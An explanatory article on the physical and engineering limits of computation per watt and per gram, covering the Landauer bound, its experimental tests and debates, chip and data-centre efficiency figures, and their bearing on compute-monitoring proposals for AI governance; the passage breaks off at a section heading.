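# Physical limits on computation per watt and per gram

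## What is measured: operations, energy and mass

Computation per watt and computation per gram measure how much work a computer can do with a given amount of power or mass. Every computer turns the energy it draws into heat, so both quantities have limits. Some limits come from physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Others come from the engineering needed to make switches reliable, run them fast, send signals down wires and carry the heat away. Present-day chips use vastly more energy than Landauer's minimum, and much of the subject concerns why they do and how much of the excess engineers could eliminate.

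The question matters for AI policy because many proposals for restraining dangerous AI depend on capable systems needing large, conspicuous machines. In the regime Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window*, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. This is conceivable today because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Running a model is already far easier to hide than training one, since a system that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. Better algorithms also make monitoring harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*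 (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about threefold per year and growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold, and concludes that monitors would have to cover more and more hardware to catch the same capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this erosion as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules of this type. Whether a small, cool device could support a dangerous system depends on how many operations the algorithms require and how many physics and engineering allow the device to supply.

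### Bits, gates and operations

A bit is a choice between two states, written 0 and 1. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes one bit from others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts about six transistors in an AND gate made with CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present-day chips. An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. An operation is logically irreversible if its inputs cannot be recovered from its outputs.

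Ho and colleagues estimate how many transistor switches it takes to multiply two 4-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 15). They start with a circuit of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). These use 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, for a total of 368. The researchers reduce this to 300 because designers of a whole circuit can save some parts. In practical devices, only about a tenth of the transistors switch during any one operation, so one multiplication takes about 30 switches. Real chips also have a good deal of control circuitry, so the estimate ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches.

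Most AI hardware works on floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation, which consist of some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The most common step in a neural network is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. It counts as two FLOP by convention, but vendors may count it as one or two "operations" in product brochures, so readers have to check which.

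A chip's speed depends heavily on precision, the number of bits that each number occupies. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (FP16), 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers (FP4). These are dense figures, which count only the multiplications the chip performs. NVIDIA also quotes a sparse figure of 50 × 10^15 for FP4, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The quoted speeds for this one chip therefore differ by a factor of more than twelve.

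### Joules, watts and thermal noise

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Operations per joule and operations per second per watt are the same quantity, because the seconds cancel:

(operations / second) ÷ (joules / second) = operations / joule

Ho and colleagues give the dense FP16 speed of NVIDIA's older H100 chip as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists 5,600 watts for a board of eight, or 700 watts each. In one second the chip does 989 trillion operations and uses 700 joules. Dividing operations per second by watts, or operations by joules, gives 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule.

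Rearranging the formula gives the power that a task requires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses the formula to estimate how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support, but it applies equally well to a desktop computer. A program that needs 10^15 operations per second draws a kilowatt on hardware that delivers 10^12 operations per joule, and one watt on hardware that delivers 10^15.

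The random thermal energy in a device is on the scale of kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by absolute temperature, which is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. A switch whose two states differ in energy by much less than this will constantly flip by accident. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. Physicists state it in joules per kelvin and information theorists in bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the conversion as k ln 2 per bit, or about 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Multiplying this by temperature gives kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. At 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at this minimum.

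### Why the units need a conversion

Sharma compares supercomputers, AI chips, the human brain and the Landauer bound in a single table, but warns that the comparison is only qualitative because one FLOP involves many changes of individual bits. The gap between a chip's operations per joule and the Landauer bound therefore does not directly measure the room for improvement.

The number of multiplications possible per joule depends on how many transistor switches each one takes. Suppose each switch in a 4-bit multiplication erases one bit and uses exactly the Landauer minimum energy, so that a joule is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 switches. That allows about 1.2 × 10^19 multiplications at 30 switches each, but only 1.2 × 10^17 at 3,000 switches each, a hundredfold difference under the same physical law. One erasure per switch is also an assumption, and a multiplier that erased fewer bits would perform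 more multiplications per joule.

Operations are even harder to count in synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, because nobody designed them to perform a defined operation. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sharma reports estimates of its processing rate from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 per joule. The low end counts only the signals that cross synapses. The higher figures add the processing within the branches of each cell, and then slower chemical signalling. Counting a synaptic event as a hundred FLOP instead of one makes the brain's calculated efficiency a hundred times higher without any new evidence about the brain.

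| Event | Number per joule | Conversion assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Bit erasure at the Landauer bound, 300 K | 3.5 × 10^20 | None |
| 4-bit multiplication at the same bound | 1.2 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^19 | 30 to 3,000 erasures per multiplication |
| Brain "operation" | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second at 20 watts |

### Law, technology and product

The table can also mislead because its top two rows describe a bound that no machine comes near, while its bottom row describes a working organ. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) sorts limits into fundamental, material, device, circuit and system limits, but a coarser division is enough for energy.

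A law limit holds for any device, whatever its materials. The Landauer bound is one, but it applies only to erasing information at a stated temperature, so a computation that erased nothing would not be subject to it. A technology limit holds for one family of devices. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could at best reach about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, a few hundred times more than chips now on sale. They assume that the chip runs near room temperature and that each transistor loses its stored energy as heat when it switches. A machine that recovered some of that energy could exceed their figure without breaking any law of physics. A product figure describes what a customer can buy this year and does not show how much improvement is possible.

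Confusing these leads to predictions that are too pessimistic or too optimistic. Chipmakers print circuits with light. Markov recalls that 193-nanometre light, focused through the best lenses, makes a spot about 69 nanometres wide, which seemed to rule out transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers went on to use the same light for chips of the 45- and 22-nanometre generations, and later the 14-nanometre one, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that its blurred image came out right. Diffraction still limits the size of the spot, but features can be smaller than the spot. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap was too optimistic when it forecast 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation. No physical law ruled out that speed, but in practice heat limited the chips to 3 to 4 gigahertz.

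### The boundary of the measurement

An efficiency figure also depends on where the meter sits. The Rubin chip is a good example because figures exist at several scales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the power of one chip as 2.3 kilowatts, up from an earlier 1.8. A rack holds 72 of them, along with ordinary processors and network switches, and NVIDIA plans for 227 kilowatts per rack. NVIDIA also specifies a 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 chips. The server maker Supermicro, in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 chips. Dividing NVIDIA's dense FP4 speeds by these powers gives:

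| Boundary | Power per chip | FP4 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 2.3 kW | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| One rack (72 chips) | 3.2 kW | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Whole facility, NVIDIA | 2.5 kW | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Whole facility, Supermicro | 4.3 kW | 0.8 × 10^13 |

NVIDIA's facility has a higher calculated efficiency than the racks inside it because the calculation counts every chip at peak speed but uses a power budget too small to run every rack at maximum power. The facility's 40,000 chips fill about 556 racks, which at 227 kilowatts each would need 126 megawatts before cooling. NVIDIA's design relies on software that shifts power between racks, on the expectation that they will not all need their maximum at once. Buyers will still see the facility figure increasingly often, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that NVIDIA now uses the 100-megawatt facility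 as its unit.

The usual measure for data center buildings is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, with new large sites often at 1.3 or lower. At the average PUE, about a third of the electricity does not reach the computing equipment.

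*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports energy measurements from the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the host processors and their memory, 0.02 for idle machines held in reserve, and 0.02 for the building. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours.

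Applying even the Landauer bound requires specifying the system's boundary. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a device that receives blank memory from outside. It can copy information into that memory with arbitrarily little heat, because copying onto a blank is reversible. Its bits per joule can then grow without limit, because the heat from blanking the memory was released outside the boundary and isn't counted.

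### Efficient is not the same as light

Mass depends more than power does on where the boundary is drawn. The board of eight H100 chips weighs 24 kilograms. According to NVIDIA, the complete server weighs up to 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Both have the same arithmetic speed, so measuring the whole server instead of the board cuts operations per joule by a factor of 1.8 and operations per second per gram by a factor of 5.4.

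A machine can also be very efficient and very heavy. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, the predecessor of the Rubin rack, performs about 1.2 × 10^13 operations per joule at its advertised sparse FP4 peak, about three-quarters of the Rubin rack's 1.6 × 10^13 on the same measure. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* reports that the GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts.

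Some ways of saving energy add weight. Markov notes that circuits running slowly at very low voltage may use 100 times less energy per operation. Suppose they also run 1,000 times slower. A designer would then need 1,000 times as many of them to keep the same total speed, so a one-kilogram processor that drew a kilowatt would become a tonne of circuitry that drew ten watts. Superconducting circuits can dissipate very little energy, but they work at around 4 kelvin, so the refrigerator's energy use and mass must be counted too. An inspector searching for hidden computers would miss the ten-watt machine by looking at electricity use, but would have a much better chance of finding it by tracking chip shipments.

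## The Landauer bound: the minimum heat of erasing a bit

The Landauer bound is the minimum heat released per erased bit, averaged over many erasures. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Landauer derived it while trying to find the minimum power that a computer needs. The bound rests on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system does not fall on average.

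### From two states to one

A one-bit memory can be as simple as a particle that sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. The barrier has to be several times higher than kT, or thermal motion will soon carry the particle across. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the bound for this kind of memory.

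1. Suppose the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2.
2. A reset leaves the particle in the left well wherever it started. Only one state remains, with entropy k ln 1, or zero. The memory has lost k ln 2.
3. The second law does not let the total fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
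4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin this comes to:

(1.381 × 10^-23 J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 J

The energy comes from whatever pushes the particle. If the wells are equally deep, the particle ends with no more energy than it had at the start, and all the work of pushing it becomes heat. The derivation does not depend on the memory's material or mechanism.

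An unreliable reset has a lower minimum heat because some uncertainty about the bit remains. If the reset succeeds with probability p, the bound becomes kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This is zero at p = 0.5, where the reset achieves nothing, and about 0.49 kT at p = 0.95. *Partial erasure of a bit* reports an experimental test with a particle in an adjustable double well, where the minimum average work was consistent with this formula.

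### What an AND gate and an addition erase

The same reasoning applies to any operation that merges states. The minimum heat is T times the entropy the memory loses, or kT ln 2 for each bit of information lost. *Verification of Information Thermodynamics in a Trapped Ion System* states this general rule and applies it to two bits. The two bits have four equally likely states and so an entropy of 2k ln 2, which means that clearing both releases at least 2kT ln 2 of heat.

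Now take an AND gate that overwrites its two inputs with its output, and suppose that all four input pairs are equally likely. An output of 1, which occurs a quarter of the time, shows that both inputs were 1, so no information is lost. An output of 0 leaves three possible pairs, and log2 3, or 1.58 bits, are gone. The average loss is:

¾ × log2 3 = 1.19 bits

The minimum heat at 300 kelvin is 1.19 times the Landauer bound, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules.

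Adding two 8-bit numbers also loses information. Each number runs from 0 to 255, which makes 65,536 possible pairs, or 16 bits of information. The sum runs from 0 to 510, but some sums are much likelier than others because only one pair adds up to 0, while 256 pairs add up to 255. When c pairs share a sum, a machine that keeps only the sum loses log2 c bits. The average loss over all 65,536 pairs is 7.28 bits, which releases at least 2.1 × 10^-20 joules of heat.

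The loss depends on which records the machine keeps. If it keeps the first number and overwrites the second with the sum, it can recover the second by subtraction, so it has erased nothing and the bound sets no minimum heat for the addition. A circuit may also erase more than 7.28 bits. An ordinary adder produces intermediate carries, and overwriting these one gate at a time can add to the loss.

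| Operation | Bits of information before | After | Lost | Minimum heat at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset one bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.9 × 10^-21 J |
| Invert one bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| AND, inputs overwritten | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 3.4 × 10^-21 J |
| Add two 8-bit numbers, both overwritten | 16 | 8.72 | 7.28 | 2.1 × 10^-20 J |
| Same addition, one number kept | 16 | 16 | 0 | None |

### Copying and moving a bit

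Copying a bit onto a blank memory cell has no minimum heat. If we write the original and the blank as a pair, the pair is (0,0) or (1,0) before the copy and (0,0) or (1,1) afterwards. There are two possibilities at each stage, so the entropy stays the same. The step also works in reverse, so a machine can clear a duplicate without any minimum heat as long as it uses the original to do so. Copying onto a cell that holds unknown data reduces four possible pairs to two, which erases one bit, so the bound applies in full.

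Moving a bit means copying it and then using the copy to clear the original, so moving a bit has no minimum heat either. *Algorithmic Entropy and Landauer's Principle Link Microscopic System Behaviour* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who distinguishes moving information into another bit of the computer from losing it to the untraceable motion of molecules, where it becomes entropy.

Experiments have shown that operations that don't erase information can dissipate less than kT ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers passed charge slowly through a resistor, without erasing known data, and lost far less than that amount. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT, which dissipated only 0.01 kT. Irreversible operations in the same work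 dissipated much more than kT ln 2. Wires and transistors in actual chips lose energy whenever they copy or move a bit, but this is due to how they are engineered rather than to a physical limit.

### Measuring the heat of one erasure

Nobody tested the bound directly for half a century, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure with ordinary instruments. Tests became possible once physicists learned to calculate heat and work from the path of a single particle and the forces on it.

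Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created the two wells. To erase the bit, the researchers reduced the laser's power, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's movements, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average approached the bound from above. In some single runs the bead released less heat than the bound, or even absorbed heat, because thermal motion carried it towards the chosen well.

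The later analysis by Bérut and colleagues puts the long-time limit at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.69 kT, with error bars of 0.15 kT on the individual points. The result is weaker because the resets succeeded at most about 95% of the time and the average covers only the runs in which the bead ended in the chosen well. The slowest set of runs had a success rate of about 80%, which lowers the bound to 0.19 kT. The average heat over all of those runs, including the failed ones, was 0.26 kT.

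Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed this weakness. Their particle was 200 nanometres wide, and the wells existed only in software. Every 10 milliseconds a computer located the particle in a camera image and applied a voltage to push it as a real double well would. This let the researchers raise the barrier to 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental hops. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells, so the particle could end in either one. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is the most persuasive of the tests because the two procedures differ in little except whether two states become one.

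Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used bits closer to real hardware. Each was a flat piece of nickel-iron alloy less than 100 nanometres across, magnetised in one of two directions. To erase the bits, one magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions and a second pushed the magnets into the chosen one. The researchers tracked the magnetisation with a laser spot covering about 10,000 magnets and calculated the energy loss from it. Five trials at 300 kelvin gave (6.09 ± 1.43) × 10^-21 joules per bit, about twice the bound. Runs between 300 and 400 kelvin gave (4.2 ± 0.9) × 10^-21 joules per bit. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to small misalignments among the magnets. The scatter between runs was also too large to show the expected rise with temperature, so the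 experiment is a looser test than the feedback trap.

Gaudenzi, Burzurí and colleagues erased bits in a crystal of magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin (*Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage*, 2017; published in *Nature Physics* in 2018). Each molecule contains eight iron ions that act together as one magnet. A sideways magnetic field lets this magnet quantum tunnel through its energy barrier instead of going over it. The measured work was (1.18 ± 0.33) × 10^-23 joules per bit, compared with a Landauer bound of 0.96 × 10^-23 joules. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the molecules would settle in about 200 nanoseconds at full field.

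Dividing each result by kT puts them on one scale, where the bound is 0.69:

| Experiment | Memory | Energy per erasure, in kT |
|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Bead in a laser trap | 0.72 (points ± 0.15) |
| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| Hong and colleagues, 300 K | Nanomagnets | 1.45 ± 0.35 |
| Gaudenzi and colleagues, 1 K | Magnetic molecules | 0.86 ± 0.24 |

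Some experiments have gone below kT ln 2 without breaking the second law. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, did so with a memory whose two wells were unequal in size. A particle has more entropy in the larger well, so resetting the memory into that well reduces the memory's entropy by less than k ln 2. The results still follow the general rule that the heat released is at least T times the entropy lost.

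Quantum versions of the principle need extra terms because a memory can be correlated with its surroundings. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) tested such a version with one trapped ion. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues extended the principle to many-body systems in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025). They prepared two coupled clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and cut the coupling in about two milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the atoms as the system and the rest as its environment, then followed the entropy and energy of each. The results agreed with a generalised form of the principle that relates entropy change to energy flow in any process, but the experiment did not measure the heat of erasing a bit. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*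 (2026) examines erasure in memories with little friction, and *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) compares the energy needed for quantum and classical resets that share the same bound.

The figures for the four experiments in the table include only the energy that the memory exchanges with its surroundings. They exclude the energy used by the lasers, cameras, computers and electromagnets, which is far greater. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* notes that the nanomagnet figure excludes the energy needed to create the magnetic fields. The omission is reasonable in a test of the bound, but it matters in the argument over whether the bound is the right limit for a complete machine.

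### Norton's objections

Much of that argument began with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. The demon would create a temperature difference without doing work, and an engine could then run on that difference, violating the second law. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, answered that the demon has to remember what it sees and must eventually erase that memory, which releases enough heat to cancel the gain.

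John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks this argument explains nothing. His *Too Good to be True* (2025) restates a dilemma that he and John Earman posed in the 1990s. Either the argument assumes the second law, and the bound merely restates part of it, or it needs a new principle connecting information with heat that nobody has independently justified. Bennett accepted the first alternative in 2003 and defended the bound as a way to correct the common mistaken belief that every elementary act of information processing must dissipate about kT. Norton's objection counts against the claim that Landauer discovered a new law of nature, but it gives little reason to think a computer could beat the bound, since a consequence of the second law is as secure as the law itself.

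Norton also disputes step 1 of the derivation. A stored bit has a definite value, even if somebody doesn't know it, and does not wander between 0 and 1 as a gas molecule wanders around a box. Norton denies that this ignorance gives the memory any thermodynamic entropy. He says the entropy appears when the eraser lowers the barrier and the particle starts to wander. Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan, in a letter to the review Inference (2019), agree that lowering the barrier is the irreversible step but argue that every eraser needs a similar step. A device could measure the bit and move the particle only if the bit was 1, but the device would then hold a record of the result, so the information would have moved elsewhere. Norton replies that this is a guess about how all possible erasers work.

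The two sides differ less in practice than the tone of their exchange suggests. Norton's own 2025 calculation covers erasers that treat 0 and 1 alike, and it gives an entropy increase of at least k ln 2 per reset for a memory whose two states have equal phase-space volume. The results differ when the data are predictable. If 90% of the bits are 0, the standard formula gives a minimum of 0.33 kT per reset, while Norton's gives 0.69 kT unless the designer makes the memory's two wells unequal to match the odds.

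Norton's third objection, in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, is to the usual assumption that machines can carry out some molecular-scale steps with almost no dissipation. He argues that thermal fluctuations prevent this. A process that creates no entropy is as likely to run backwards as forwards. To be r times as likely to complete as to reverse, it must create entropy of k ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, or about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. This requirement would apply to every step, including copying and moving, whether or not it erased anything.

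In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) respond to critics by defending a proof that any device that beat the bound could drive a cycle that violated the second law. In *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, Norton objects that the proof relies on steps that fluctuations would disrupt. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, avoids relying on such steps by deriving the bound from statistical mechanics, using average heat and allowing large fluctuations in any single run. He shows that if one procedure takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, the average dissipation over the two is at least kT ln 2. He also argues that when no states merge, sufficiently slow changes can make the average dissipation arbitrarily small.

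In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), Myrvold and Norton later agreed that their results are compatible, because Myrvold leaves out the apparatus that changes the fields and moves the walls, while Norton counts it. The experiments also leave out the apparatus, so they cannot be used to decide between the two results. Neither result allows ordinary erasure below the bound. Norton's would make the true minimum higher and reduce the energy saved by avoiding erasure. The size of that reduction depends on the number of steps, since each step dissipates energy. Norton notes that Bennett's proposed "Brownian" computer, which drifts through a calculation by thermal motion, reduces this dissipation by turning the whole computation into one long, slow step.

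### Erasure without an energy cost

Step 4 of the derivation assumes that the surroundings take up entropy as heat. In 2011 Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed that the surroundings could instead take it up through a change in another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum. For example, a collection of atoms whose spins can point up or down with equal energy has little entropy when nearly all the spins point up. A machine could transfer a bit's entropy to the atoms by disordering some of the spins, which would change their total angular momentum but not their energy.

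The difficulty is that each erasure depletes the supply of aligned spins. Realigning spins in ordinary warm surroundings releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each k ln 2 of entropy removed from them. The blank memory that Takahashi and Hayashi describe has the same drawback, because somebody must prepare it. Jordan and Manikandan note a similar problem with a "squeezed" heat bath, one whose thermal fluctuations an experimenter has altered. Erasure into such a bath can take less than kT ln 2 of energy, but preparing the bath also takes energy. A device could therefore run below the bound while its supplies lasted, but not if it had to replenish them from a warm environment.

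### Cold computers and cold surroundings

The bound is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer seems an easy way to lower it. At 4 kelvin the minimum is 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at 300. In a warm room, however, a refrigerator has to keep the computer cold. The second law sets the least work W that any refrigerator needs to move heat Q from a cold temperature Tc to a warm one Th:

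W = Q (Th/Tc − 1)

The room receives both the original heat and the refrigerator's work, or Q × Th/Tc in total. Substituting kTc ln 2 for Q gives kTh ln 2, the minimum for a computer at room temperature. To keep a computer at 4 kelvin, the refrigerator must do 74 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, and actual refrigerators need more. Cooling may still reduce other losses, but it cannot lower the total heat below the bound for the room.

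Naturally cold surroundings do lower the bound, because no refrigerator is needed. The gain on Earth is small. Releasing heat into seawater at 275 kelvin lowers the minimum by 8% compared with 300 kelvin. Deep space, at about 2.7 kelvin, would allow a minimum of 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, roughly 110 times lower. A computer there could lose heat only by radiating it, and radiated power falls with the fourth power of the surface's temperature. A radiator at 30 kelvin emits 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300 kelvin, while the minimum heat per erasure is only 10 times smaller. Each square metre could therefore support 1,000 times fewer erasures per second, so a cold computer in space would perform more operations per joule but far fewer per gram.

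## Why real erasure costs more: reliability, speed and design

The experiments that came close to the Landauer bound erased bits slowly, and in the bead experiment about one reset in twenty failed. A working computer has to reset bits in nanoseconds, almost never fail, and work for any data. Each requirement can add heat to the basic kT ln 2.

Unlike Landauer's heat, the added heat can't be recovered as work. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston that slowly squeezes the particle into the bottom half erases the bit and releases kT ln 2 of heat. If the piston then slowly withdraws, the particle pushes on it and returns the work, but the bit becomes random again. A fast piston wastes some work that no later expansion can return.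 Entropy production measures this loss. It equals the heat released divided by the temperature, minus the entropy that the memory has lost. Physicists calculate it with stochastic thermodynamics, a field developed over the past two decades for small, fluctuating systems far from equilibrium.

### Reliability and the height of the barrier

Thermal motion occasionally carries a stored bit over the barrier between its two states. For a barrier of energy E, the error rate ε is roughly exp(−E/kT), so the barrier needed for a given error rate is:

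E = kT ln(1/ε)

The table gives the result at 300 kelvin. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.

| Error rate | Barrier in kT | In joules | In electronvolts | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 6.9 | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 10^-15 | 34.5 | 1.4 × 10^-19 | 0.89 | 50 |
| 10^-25 | 57.6 | 2.4 × 10^-19 | 1.49 | 83 |

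Computers need the lower rates because they perform so many operations. Michael Frank, a computer scientist who works on reversible computing, gives the example of a processor with a billion gates running at 10 gigahertz (Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*). In three years it performs about 10^27 gate operations, so allowing only one error in that time requires an error rate of 10^-27 and a barrier of 62 kT. Because the barrier depends on the logarithm of the error rate, cutting the rate ten-billion-fold, from 10^-15 to 10^-25, raises the barrier by only two-thirds.

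Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, apply the formula to an electron in one of two wells. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the electron crosses by accident half the time, so it stores no information. If the barrier is thinner than about 5 nanometres, the electron can also tunnel through it, so the barrier must be even higher. They conclude that practical barriers must be much higher than kT ln 2, and that the energy used to operate the switch turns into heat if the process is irreversible.

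In a later set of slides, *The Reversible Computing Question*, Frank (2006) puts the reliability limit at around 1 eV per bit operation for every technology that does not recover its energy. That allows about 6 × 10^18 bit operations per joule, compared with 3.5 × 10^20 at the Landauer bound. At 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit multiplication, this is 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^15 multiplications per joule.

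### Does the barrier energy have to be lost?

The 1 eV figure limits all computers only if a switch must lose its barrier energy each time it operates. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, calculated the heat from circuits in which charge moves within single molecules, and argued that a switch need not lose this energy. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’*, objected that changing a barrier requires charging or discharging a capacitor, and that the current produces heat as it flows through resistance. They concluded that changing a barrier always loses energy in proportion to its height.

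In a reply published alongside the comment, Craig Lent compared resistance to friction in a heat engine. Every real engine has friction. Better lubrication can reduce it but cannot raise the engine's efficiency above the maximum that the second law allows. Resistive losses are likewise "inevitable but not fundamental". Designers can reduce them by switching more slowly. Some molecules can switch in 10^-13 seconds, so devices that switch more slowly than that could still be very fast.

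Lent has the stronger argument about physical law. Resistance guarantees some loss, but the loss shrinks as the charging slows, so it is not a fixed share of the barrier energy. Frank makes the same distinction between energy "involved" in an operation and energy "dissipated" by it. The feedback-trap experiment by Jun and colleagues also supports Lent's argument, because a slow erasure took only 0.71 kT of work with a barrier 13 kT high. However, that figure excludes energy lost in the apparatus, which is where Zhirnov and Cavin expect the loss. Whether a complete machine can save most of the energy is an engineering question.

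A reset can be reliable and still use little energy if it is done slowly. Suppose a designer resets a random bit by raising the energy of the 1 state until the memory falls into 0. For an error rate of 10^-25, the 1 state must end up 57.6 kT above the 0 state. If the designer raises it suddenly, the memory is in the 1 state half the time and then releases the full 57.6 kT as it falls, so the average is 28.8 kT. If the designer raises it slowly, the memory almost always leaves the 1 state while the gap is still a few kT, and raising the empty state the rest of the way takes no work. The average work for a slow rise is kT ln[2/(1 + exp(−E/kT))], which approaches kT ln 2 as the gap E grows.

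Erasing many bits together can also spread the cost of reliability. Suppose the designer gives every string of N bits an extra energy E, except the string of all zeros. After the memory settles, the chance that it is in one of the wrong strings is about 2^N × exp(−E/kT). Setting this equal to ε gives:

E = N kT ln 2 + kT ln(1/ε)

The reliability term appears once, however many bits there are. For 100 bits and an error rate of 10^-25, the total is 127 kT, or 1.27 kT per bit, even if the energy rises suddenly. But each bit still needs its own barrier to hold its value before and after the erasure, and nothing guides the memory towards the all-zeros string, so it would have to find one string among 2^100, or about 10^30, by chance. The argument therefore refutes the idea that physics requires extra energy for the reliability of each bit separately, but it does not describe a practical eraser.

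### The cost of a symmetric clock

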